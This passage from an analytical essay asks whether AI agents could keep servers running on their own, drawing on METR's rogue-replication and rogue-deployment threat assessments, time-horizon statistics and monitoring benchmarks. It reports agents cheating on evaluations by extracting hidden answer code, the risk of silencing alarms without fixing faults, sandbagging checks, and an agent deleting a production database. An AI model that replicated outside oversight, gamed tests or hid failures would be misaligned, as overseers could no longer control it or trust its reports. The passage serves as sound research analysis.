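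METR's own tests depend on people for this kind of work. An evaluation consists of around 1,000 runs and should in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart them because the software that runs the tasks breaks or the tasks need fixing. Agents might be able to do these repairs, but the horizon figures come from tests in which people keep the system working, so they can't establish that agents would do it themselves.

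### How METR reasoned from a coding horizon

METR's November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the closest published example of the argument. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models might soon be capable of rogue replication, which includes maintaining the resources they run on. It inferred the answer mostly from the models' coding performance.

METR first checked that the model fitted the existing trend, then projected the trend six months ahead. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible starting points and growth rates, and moved the starting point back by 60 days because OpenAI might have had equally capable models in-house before the release. METR's worst case, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It used 20 hours as its upper bound to allow for other reasonable ways of making the projection.

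Finally, METR reasoned that agents below that bound would probably fail more than half the time at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, including the robust inference system. METR had never built that task, so it had no human completion time or agent result for it. It had working versions of two other tasks, a program that advises on when and where to stargaze and a text adventure game. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each, counting three by an early version of the model. METR concluded that agents developed over the next six months were unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the resources needed for rogue replication.

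METR had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5 a few months earlier. It found that further development was unlikely to make rogue replication possible, so long as the next improvement was no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. METR was more confident in the measurements, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), because it used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions about the model.

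In both cases METR inferred from a model's short coding horizon that it could not survive independently. That inference works if coding ability is necessary for upkeep. The coding view goes further and holds that a long enough coding horizon will be sufficient, or nearly so.

METR itself gives reasons to doubt that coding ability is sufficient. In its experience, agents generally do better on software benchmarks than in messier real settings. It notes that agents able to solve many hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An agent trying to avoid detection by police or fraud investigators would, it says, need to be much more reliable at much more complex operations.

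Two of METR's studies of early-2025 agents support the discount. In a randomised trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, even though they thought the tools had made them faster. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 submissions METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed an average of 26 minutes' work, mostly because they lacked adequate tests of their own or proper documentation. Both projects had high standards, and newer models may do much better. But an agent that maintains itself has to keep relying on any untested code it adds.

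METR therefore supports the coding view with qualifications. It expects coding horizons to set a rough upper limit on how well agents can maintain themselves, but it doesn't use them to forecast how well agents will do in practice. Once horizons are long enough that this limit no longer rules out self-maintenance, they still give no positive reason to think that agents are capable of it.

### The projection and later measurements

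Horizons did approach that limit during 2026. METR produced all the figures in the table, but the GPT-5.3-Codex figure is quoted from the website Aigazine, and the two figures for February and March are quoted from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which repeats them from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

| Period | Models | 50% horizon | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | OpenAI's, including unreleased ones | 13 h 25 min | Worst-case projection, older task collection | METR |
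| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | About 6.5 h | Larger task collection, before a correction in March | Aigazine |
| February–March 2026 | Best public models from any developer | About 12 h (5–61 h) | Summary of the public frontier | Metavert |
| February–March 2026 | Companies' best internal models | Probably 16 h or more | METR's judgment | Metavert |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5–40 h) | Cheating counted as failure | METR |

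Both of the OpenAI models that were measured were below the projection's worst case, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still below it two months after the period the projection covered. The companies' internal models had probably exceeded the worst case by mid-March. This doesn't refute the projection, because it was for OpenAI alone and the internal models also included ones from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Changes in METR's method make the comparison even less exact. Its January expansion of the task set raised its estimate for GPT-5 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), a modelling mistake had also inflated recent models' results, and correcting it in March lowered them by up to 20%. The 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore be closer to five. METR's projection seems to have been reasonable for OpenAI but too low for the industry as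 a whole.

By June, the estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as success had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's estimate only to 3 hours 50 minutes, but it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 11.3 hours to more than 270. Discarding the runs with cheating gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

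An agent could also cheat at upkeep by silencing an alarm without fixing the fault, which would pass a crude health check but leave its system broken. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs initially scored as successes.

The horizon also shrinks when the required reliability rises. The best public models in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half. METR notes that some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to detect, are worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more. Unattended repairs to a system that an agent depends on are probably among them.

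### What METR has concluded since

METR now relies less on task length as a proxy for dangerous autonomy. In June 2026 it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Because the task-length estimate was so uncertain, METR based this judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities. It gave no separate verdict on rogue replication.

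METR's most relevant statement since the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment is in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report examines "rogue deployments," or groups of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust.

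According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence for this included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used their agents, as well as a task horizon. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, for example, they recreated complex programs without seeing the source code. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and anticipating opponents.

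So by early 2026, agents could finish some software projects longer than the 20-hour tasks on METR's list, yet METR still didn't think they could keep a rogue deployment going against determined opposition. That is some evidence that a long coding horizon isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about ordinary upkeep, because METR counted a deployment as robust only if it could survive a company's serious attempt to shut it down, while the university group's assistant only has to survive full disks and expired certificates. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

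## Whether a task horizon predicts how long an agent survives

Even without an opponent, a server left alone for months develops many small faults, and one bad repair could end the agent's run. Estimating an agent's chance of lasting 90 days from its task horizon requires knowing how its success rate changes with task length and what happens when it fails.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest answer comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He proposes that agents have a constant hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far, never changes. The minutes are those a person would need for the work, so an agent that finishes faster than a person gains no advantage. The chance of success on a task of length t is then

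p(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent succeeds half the time on a task of length T and a quarter of the time on a task twice as long. The 80% horizon is about a third of T, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord compared this curve with METR's data on six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter, though he ran no formal test. He explains the fit by proposing that a long task consists of many steps, that failing any one step fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

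On this model, how the work is divided doesn't affect its difficulty. Thirty one-hour incidents that must all be resolved are as hard as one thirty-hour task. METR's rule that a thousand one-hour problems are still a one-hour task would then affect only what the work is called. This suits the coding view, because 90 days of upkeep can be treated as one long task, and a longer horizon improves survival by a predictable amount.

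### Thirty incidents in ninety days

Suppose the university group's server has thirty incidents in its 90 days, each of which would take a skilled person an hour to fix. Suppose also that the agent has a horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR's older tasks could measure reliably. The results below illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured most of the inputs.

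The agent handles each incident with probability 2^(−1/16), or 0.958, so its chance of handling all thirty is 0.958^30, or 0.27. With a 40-hour horizon, roughly what has been reported for the newest models, that chance would be 0.59.

These are chances of survival only if every mishandled incident is fatal, meaning that the agent cannot continue without human help. If only a fraction f of them are fatal, and there are n incidents, then

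survival = (1 − f(1 − p))^n.

If one in ten mishandled incidents is fatal, the 16-hour agent has an 88% chance of surviving. To reach 90%, it would need a horizon of 19 hours. If every mishandled incident is fatal, it would need 197 hours, or 3.6 more doublings, which would take about eleven months at METR's estimate of 89 days per doubling. So in this example, making nine in ten mistakes recoverable reduces the horizon needed for 90% survival by about 3.3 doublings, or ten months of progress.

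### The same horizon with a shallower curve

The constant-hazard curve fits some models badly. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, so the model failed short tasks much more often than the curve predicts from its 50% horizon.

METR's logistic curve can accommodate this with a lower slope, β. Its 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, so with times in minutes,

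β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585.

METR's March 2026 figures imply almost the same slope for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so Opus 4.5 isn't an outlier. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope was steeper, though, at about 0.8.

If the horizon stays at 16 hours and only the slope changes, to a β of 0.585, the agent handles a one-hour incident with probability 1 / (1 + (1/16)^0.585), or 0.835. Its probability of handling all thirty is about 0.004.

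| Curve, with a 16-hour horizon | One incident handled | All thirty handled | One 30-hour task done | Survival if one failure in ten is fatal | Doublings for 90% survival if every failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.958 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 3.6 |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.045 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 6.2 |
| Logistic, β = 0.585 | 0.835 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 9.9 |

The last row requires a horizon of about 15,700 hours, or nearly eight years of a person's working time. At 89 days per doubling, ten doublings would take almost two and a half years. That estimate is too unreliable to use as a forecast because it extrapolates the curve far beyond the tasks it is based on, but the difference between the rows is large.

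Short and long work are also no longer equivalent. With the shallow curve, the agent would finish a single thirty-hour task 41% of the time but would handle all of thirty one-hour incidents less than half a percent of the time. Two agents with the same 16-hour horizon but different curves could therefore survive on the server for very different lengths of time. The success rate on tasks as long as a typical incident is more useful than the horizon for predicting survival.

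An agent that had to succeed at thirty one-hour coding jobs in a row would do just as badly, so none of this makes upkeep a separate skill.

### How much depends on easy tasks

The slope depends heavily on tasks that ought to be trivial. METR recoded every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve could now be steeper, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under the new curve, the chance of handling all thirty incidents rises from about 0.2% to 2.4%, even though the 50% horizon is shorter.

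Small failure rates on easy work also limit survival. One of METR's alternative curves multiplies every success rate by 0.995, a figure chosen without much care and loosely inspired by how often people slip up on trivial tasks. At that rate, even an agent with an unlimited horizon would handle all thirty incidents only 86% of the time. If every failure were fatal, no increase in horizon would raise its chance of survival to 90%.

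To reach 90%, the agent needs about a 99.65% chance of handling each incident. Current tests can't establish a rate that high. METR estimates that measuring even a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. Otherwise, faulty tasks would cause more of the failures than the agent's own mistakes.

### What produces the shallow curve

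A curve could be shallower than a constant hazard rate would produce because agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, or because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Ord has moved towards the first explanation. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he withdraws the constant-hazard model in response to a reanalysis that used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall. One can write it as

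p(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ).

In a Weibull curve, the hazard is the rate at which agents that haven't yet failed do so. It stays constant over a task when the parameter κ is 1 and falls when κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. With a κ of 0.6 and a 16-hour horizon, an agent has a 0.877 probability of handling one incident and a 0.02 probability of handling all thirty. Its horizon would have to double 8.7 times to give it a 90% chance of handling all thirty. The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, but their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20, so Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

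The estimates of κ changed little as models improved. If that continues, future agents will have longer horizons but the same shallow curve, and the larger numbers of doublings in the table will apply. Tests of consistency show a similar pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tested agents on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service, running each task five times with reworded instructions and injecting faults into the tools. According to *New Paper*, the post announcing the work, reliability improved only modestly over 18 months while accuracy improved substantially.

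People's success rate falls more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord says that a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours, but that figure comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. Halving it every hour and a half gives 0.4%, so the contrast is stronger than he claims. People may be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, which would matter a great deal for upkeep. But Ord points out that mixing people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

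The same problem affects the agents' curves. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but some kinds of task are much more dangerous than others. Agents fail the dangerous kinds even when the tasks are short, so nearly all the successes at long lengths come from the safe kinds. The average curve then drops quickly at first and slowly later, as if agents became steadier with time. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less can arise from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks with rising hazards, so the curve alone cannot show that hazards fall within a task.

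Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative because they show how far success depends on the task and how far on luck. Zhao used METR's records of such attempts and found no good evidence that the hazard falls for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older collection, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer collection, that result disappeared when he kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. His analysis relies on assumptions he could not check, such as that attempts in different batches are independent. An apparently rising hazard may also only mean that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Checking this would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

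Differences in difficulty are certainly large, but their effect on the horizon is disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled them explicitly and estimated that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task is about a tenth of the one for a task of average difficulty. For the best models, the horizon for a randomly chosen task was about six minutes. METR's researchers replied that their method already came close to averaging over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that it didn't. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, which gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. Some of the disagreement comes from tasks whose lengths are only estimates. Server faults vary in difficulty, so the randomly chosen task is the right comparison for upkeep, but its 80% horizon is evidently uncertain by more than a factor of ten.

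In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how a task's difficulty for an AI model rises with the time it takes a person, and found that it barely rises between two minutes and half an hour. An agent may therefore be no more likely to succeed at renewing a certificate than at a repair that takes a person several times as long. Dividing a half-hour repair into fifteen two-minute ones could make the whole repair less likely to succeed.

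### Recurring faults

The thirty-incident calculation assumes that the outcome of each incident is independent of the others. But real servers often have the same fault repeatedly, which changes the odds of survival. An agent that can fix a fault once can probably fix it again, and one that can't will keep failing.

If the 0.585 curve comes from tasks whose hazards are each constant but differ from task to task, a formula in Zhao's paper implies that the chance of fixing one randomly chosen one-hour fault thirty times in a row equals the chance of completing one thirty-hour task, which is 41%. The chance of fixing thirty different one-hour faults is still 0.4%. So Ord's original equivalence can hold for a recurring fault even when it fails badly for a series of different faults.

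A separate analysis of METR's records, cited by Zhao, offers some support for this. The 50% horizon for solving a task in four out of four attempts was about 2.4 times shorter than for solving it in a single attempt. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and had a constant hazard.

An agent that keeps good notes might do even better, since it could reuse the first repair. But it could also keep repeating a useless repair, as the restart script did on day 66.

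### Recovery and standby copies

Evaluations often report two scores for repeated attempts: pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) derive both from one distribution of the time an agent takes to succeed. They model a run as a chain of states that ends when it reaches either success or failure. This model was consistent with the records from all seven agent frameworks they tested.

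Upkeep resembles pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed, when every mistake is fatal. It resembles pass@k, which requires only one success, when a failed repair leaves the system as it was. A wrong edit to a query can be harmless if the old version is still there. But *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a coding agent that deleted a production database, which no later attempt could undo without a good backup.

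For an agent with a 16-hour horizon to reach 90% survival, at most about one in twelve of its mistakes can be fatal under constant hazard, or one in 47 under the 0.585 curve. Backups, trial runs and automatic rollback all lower the fatal share, and they are ordinary software. So are preventive measures such as size limits and renewal jobs. If these stopped 20 of the 30 incidents, the chance of handling all the remaining ones would be 0.65 under constant hazard, compared with 0.27 for all 30.

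However, the share of mistakes that are fatal may change as agents improve. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions will fail in more complex ways, with each failure requiring more human work. Agents with longer horizons could therefore make fewer mistakes, but more serious ones on average.

A standby copy of the agent that tries again whenever the first copy fails would probably help less than if the two copies failed independently, because copies of the same model tend to fail on the same things. With independent failures, the standby would raise the chance of handling all thirty incidents from 0.27 to 0.95 under constant hazard, and from 0.004 to 0.44 with the 0.585 curve. But Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were either all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that independence would have predicted.

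A rough calculation from Zhao's typical estimate for leading models and the 0.585 curve implies that a second copy would also fail about 81% of the one-hour incidents that the first copy failed. Adding the second copy therefore raises the chance of handling all thirty incidents only to about 1.3%. Even this figure is optimistic, because each of METR's attempts starts from a clean state, while a standby copy would start with whatever changes the first copy had made to the server. A model from another company might make a better standby, although some tasks are hard for every company's models.

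### Incidents that never arrive as tasks

All these calculations assume that somebody hands the agent a problem, but on the server the agent has to notice problems itself. If it notices nine incidents in ten and every missed one is fatal, its chance of surviving thirty incidents is at most 0.9^30, or 4%, however long its task horizon. If only one in ten missed incidents is fatal, its chance is at most 0.99^30, or 74%.

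Counting the monitoring as work doesn't solve the problem. If the agent checks the server every hour for 90 days, and each check would take a person a minute, the 2,160 checks amount to 36 hours of human work. Under constant hazard with a 16-hour horizon, the agent would complete them all without a failure only 21% of the time. With the 0.585 curve, it would have practically no chance of doing so. Both figures are probably far too pessimistic, because the checks are nearly identical and a mistake in one may not matter. A short script could also run most of them without the model.

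A script can only check for problems its author thought of, and the two views disagree about the rest. The coding view holds only if software turns nearly every incident into a task before the damage is done, and if agents either become much more reliable on short tasks or make mostly recoverable mistakes. It doesn't require hazards to be constant. A poor score over thirty incidents wouldn't establish the separate-skill view, because thirty ordinary coding jobs would produce one too. That view requires evidence that agents miss or misdiagnose some incidents at a rate that falls more slowly than their failure rate on coding tasks of the same length.

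## Noticing that something has gone wrong

Vigilance is the ability to watch over a long quiet period and respond when something relevant changes. It differs from endurance because an agent that spends ten hours on a hard bug always has a next step, while an agent that watches a healthy server has almost nothing to do. The watching agent has to wait without giving up, remember what it is waiting for, ignore changes that don't matter, and act soon after one that does.

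Ignoring irrelevant changes matters because faults are rare. If 3% of the 2,160 hourly checks in the earlier example raised an alarm when nothing was wrong, the university group would get about 65 false alarms, compared with five real faults. Each false alarm costs money, and the agent may try to repair something that was working. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, treats acting at the wrong moment and failing to act as equally serious errors, and notes that researchers have barely studied how agents decide when to act.

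### Whether an agent can tire of watching

People are bad at this kind of watching. In Mackworth's 1948 experiment, subjects watched a clock hand and responded when it occasionally jumped. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that later work found performance on many such tasks falls substantially within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. These laboratory tasks tend to be boring and undemanding, so the size of the effect in real workplaces is less certain.

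A language model has no obvious equivalent of the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the decrement as a matter of attention and physiology, which a stateless text predictor lacks. If the scaffold starts the agent every hour with the same short prompt and new readings, the two-thousandth check should be no harder than the first.

But many agents keep their history in their context. *Always-On Agents* cites TriggerBench, a test of whether an agent remembers an earlier instruction when the time comes to act on it, and reports that recall gets much worse as the context grows. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) finds that even within a single answer, a model pays less attention to its prompt as it writes. That study used nine open models and answers of at most 120 tokens, so it is weak evidence about months of monitoring.

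An agent that starts afresh each time avoids this problem but depends on its notes. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) tested such notes in a small simulation. An agent moved database tables one at a time, started a long job, and left a note for whoever resumed the work. Its own notes were good enough in 20 of 20 runs after 10 tables, but in only one after 200. The note usually left out how many tables the agent had already moved. When the instructions listed the four facts the note had to contain, all 20 runs succeeded. Forgetting is therefore a more likely problem for agents than fatigue, and a checklist can prevent it if someone knows in advance which facts will matter.

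### SentinelBench

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of waiting. It has 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications, including email, a calendar and a stock-trading site. Each task lasts ten minutes, while scripted events change the pages regardless of what the agent does. In 38 "passive" tasks, the agent only has to watch and report an event, such as a share price reaching $500. In 42 "active" tasks, it has to keep looking for information or act on an event, for instance by opening each chat to check for a file. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

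The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting, the much older GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen 3.5:9B. Each model had one of two waiting tools. Plain sleep pauses the agent for a chosen number of seconds. The conditional wait takes a description, such as "a new email to arrive", and a time limit. Once a second, ordinary code compares the page's text with an earlier copy, and it calls the model only to judge whether a new difference meets the condition.

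| Model and tool | All tasks | Passive | Active | Event never happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conditional wait | 75% | 92% | 50% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 76% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, conditional wait | 48% | 63% | 12% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 53% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, conditional wait | 48% | 50% | 24% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, sleep | 49% | 39% | 36% | 95% |

When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 scored 69% with the conditional wait and 56% with sleep. The median cost per task was $0.48 with the conditional wait and $4.65 with sleep. The median reaction was slightly faster with sleep, at 39 seconds compared with 55.

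Most of the failures with the sleep tool in these longer tasks came from agents giving up early. In the logs of the ten-minute tasks, GPT-5.4 would look at the page, find nothing, and report that it had found nothing, as though the user had asked a one-off question. Agents with the sleep tool also tended to pause for only five or ten seconds, or not at all, so they had many opportunities to stop. For an agent to have a 90% chance of still watching after 2,160 hourly checks, its chance of quitting at each check would have to be below about one in 20,000. A scheduler that wakes the agent every hour, whatever the agent decided last time, removes this problem.

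This result favours the coding view, since a small piece of ordinary software removed much of the deficit. Agents can also write such software. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an automated process for improving an agent's scaffold, which found that commands returned before they had finished and that the agent was using model calls just to keep waiting. The process rewrote the tool so that it waits for up to 180 seconds itself. Developers also put advice about waiting into their tools. One scaffold quoted in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions not to poll for events that will wake the model anyway, and to schedule a long fallback wake-up instead.

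However, GPT-5.4 completed about four fewer active tasks with the conditional wait than with sleep. This is probably because some of the events in these tasks were hidden inside messages the agent had not opened, so the tool could not detect them from the page's text.

The scores are uncertain. With 100 tasks, a 7-point gap could easily be chance and a 13-point gap is borderline, though the difference in cost is too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 might do better with more reasoning, and newer models might do better as well. The tasks were also easier than upkeep. Forty minutes is a short wait, every task stated what to look for, and most conditions stayed true once they occurred. An agent that checked late could still find a new email, but an agent doing upkeep could miss a brief burst of server errors that way.

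### The cost and speed of watching

Polling, which means checking again and again, gets expensive because the agent rereads its own history at each check. If a check costs c and each one adds h to the cost of the next, then n checks cost

nc + h × n(n + 1)/2.

The second term grows with the square of the number of checks. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, an agent that checked every 15 minutes used 273 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to wait for a ten-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour one. A plain script that called the agent once, when the job ended, used about 205 tokens however long the job took.

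The script also used fewer tokens than the coordination system that Hunt and colleagues built, which used about 920. Their system's advantage is that an agent can describe in ordinary language what it is waiting for, and a model matches incoming events to those descriptions. In 250 simple trials, the model missed 3.6% of the events that should have woken an agent, while a keyword search missed 53%. The model also raised no false alarms in 50 trials where it should have done nothing. Even so, at a miss rate of 3.6%, the chance of catching all thirty incidents in the earlier example would be about one in three.

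These simulations are pilots for WaitBench, a proposed benchmark that would keep the model fixed and vary the scaffold. One of its measures is the silent-stall rate, the share of deliberately introduced failures that nobody hears about before a deadline. Its tests would include workers that die partway through a job and events that happen just before the agent starts watching. The results would be useful evidence about upkeep, but Hunt and colleagues have piloted only three of the nine groups of tests, not including the one on failures.

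*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. In one task, the agent has to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42.1%, but scored zero on these timed tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking scored highest on them, at 8.5%. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model generated text, GPT-5's score on the timed tasks rose to 34.4%, so slowness explains a good part of the failure but not all of it. Some tasks also needed simultaneous actions, which the scaffold did not fully support.

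These models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date. The trade-off between reasoning and speed may last longer. On the timed tasks, GPT-5 scored 5.2% with minimal reasoning, 2.3% with low and zero with high. This trade-off probably matters little for most upkeep, because a disk that fills over several days doesn't need a response within three minutes. The simulated phone notifies the agent of important events, so Gaia2 mostly tests whether agents act in time rather than whether they notice.

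### Alarms that agents write for themselves

In both benchmarks, someone else decides what the agent should watch for. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether agents can decide this themselves. Agents wrote programs that played games, adjusted the capacity of a simulated online service, or compiled a daily report from several applications, then improved them over several rounds. In some versions, the agents also wrote runtime checks on the programs' assumptions. The finished programs ran without a model. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its original performance.

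The main agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol. Its checks missed 52% of the failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 55% in another arcade game, 64% in the online service and 89% in the daily report, but caught all eight in a survival game. Yet Codex could repair most of the failures its checks had missed. When the researchers called it back without saying what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 such failures in Seaquest and all 92 in the service and the report.

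The separate-skill view predicts this pattern, because the failure came before any repair began. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that the number of divers on board rose when the submarine reached one. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached any, so the check had nothing to test and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. A simple rule that raised an alarm when the number of successes fell by half missed only 7% of the Seaquest failures.

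In replays of ten-day Seaquest runs in which the program failed, the agent's own checks preserved 46% of the program's normal performance, compared with 35% if nobody ever called the agent. Perfect repairs would have added only one percentage point. Replacing the checks with a general monitor that learned what normal runs looked like would have added 35 points.

But one extra paragraph of instructions, which told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, nearly closed the gap. The share of failures its new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in the daily report. Cao and colleagues had predicted that the misses would persist. So Codex already had the ability but didn't use it until someone explained what the checks were for. This is good evidence for the coding view, at least for the strongest agents.

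After reading the same paragraph, three open models still missed between 84% and 100% of failures in the daily report, although they could repair most such failures when called on to do so. Noticing and repairing are therefore different abilities in weaker models, though the difference may shrink as models improve. The evidence doesn't show whether Codex gained the ability to notice failures by getting better at coding or because OpenAI trained it to do so directly.

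The exact percentages call for caution because a few of the changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures. Broader monitoring also raises alarms when nothing has failed. The general monitor raised an alarm in more than half of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. When the researchers told Codex to record everything it could in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of normal episodes.

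### Who watches the watcher

A crashed monitoring program cannot report its own crash. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that in every silent failure it examined, the failing component reported that it was working. People learned of the problem from bad output or an outside audit.

The usual safeguard is a watchdog, a separate program that raises an alarm when an expected signal, called a heartbeat, doesn't arrive. It should run on a different machine from the agent, so that one failure doesn't stop both. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for status messages, recommends sending the heartbeat from the agent's main work loop, along with a counter that rises whenever the agent makes progress. An independent part of the program could keep sending heartbeats while the real work was stuck. On day 66 of the server example, a progress counter would have shown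 that the agent never finished the question it kept returning to.

Standard monitoring would have caught four of the university group's five faults. A disk alarm would have warned of the full disk, an outside program that loaded the web page would have found the expired certificate, a count of failed queries would have revealed the changed interface, and the progress counter covers a fourth fault. A weekly set of questions with known answers might have caught the fifth, the declining answers, but somebody would have had to think of that test and keep its known answers up to date.

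Outside services can also fail while appearing to work. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies responses that report success but don't answer the request, as when a database ignores a filter. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public services, 61 allowed an exact check of the answer, and the other 23 allowed only weaker checks.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks in 2026, the system had 22 failures that none of its automated indicators reported at the time. A person found about 70% of them by reading the system's output.

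Several failures were in the alarms. One watchdog crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. Three alarms failed at once during a nine-hour outage. A quiet-hours setting muted the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. Another program logged a warning but sent no alert, and a restart script reported success without checking. For months, 67 checks had been running empty code and passing. In another incident, the agent wrote notes into a file reserved for heartbeat instructions. For 13 hours it answered every message with a heartbeat code, which the system then deleted, so the user received nothing.

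Wu fixed many of these problems with ordinary engineering. A separate job now checks that the watchdog is alive, outage alerts use a channel that the failed component can't disable, and Wu deliberately breaks things to confirm that each new check works. In a review of 15 incidents, the checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the recurrences in 13 cases. But the checks that existed beforehand would not have fully caught any of the 15, and in 12 cases nobody had thought to check for that kind of cause.

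The zero can't be read as a general failure rate, because Wu studied a single system, classified the incidents with help from an AI assistant, and included only failures that the automated indicators had missed. It also doesn't show a weakness peculiar to agents, because a person and an AI assistant wrote the checks together. A reader noticed most of the problems, and an unattended agent has no such reader. Wu tried to supply one by having a language model review the previous day's output. The model found real faults, including two in itself, but it also reported a truncation that had not happened.

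Some failures to notice are much simpler to fix. Hunt and colleagues looked at 16 jobs that one agent had delegated to others on a live system. Three had failed, but the system had marked them as done because it did this whenever a worker stopped, whatever the reason. Checking the worker's exit status would correct that. Two watchdogs on separate machines can also monitor each other, but if they use the same list of conditions, neither will raise an alarm about a problem that isn't on it.

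## Diagnosing and repairing failures nobody listed

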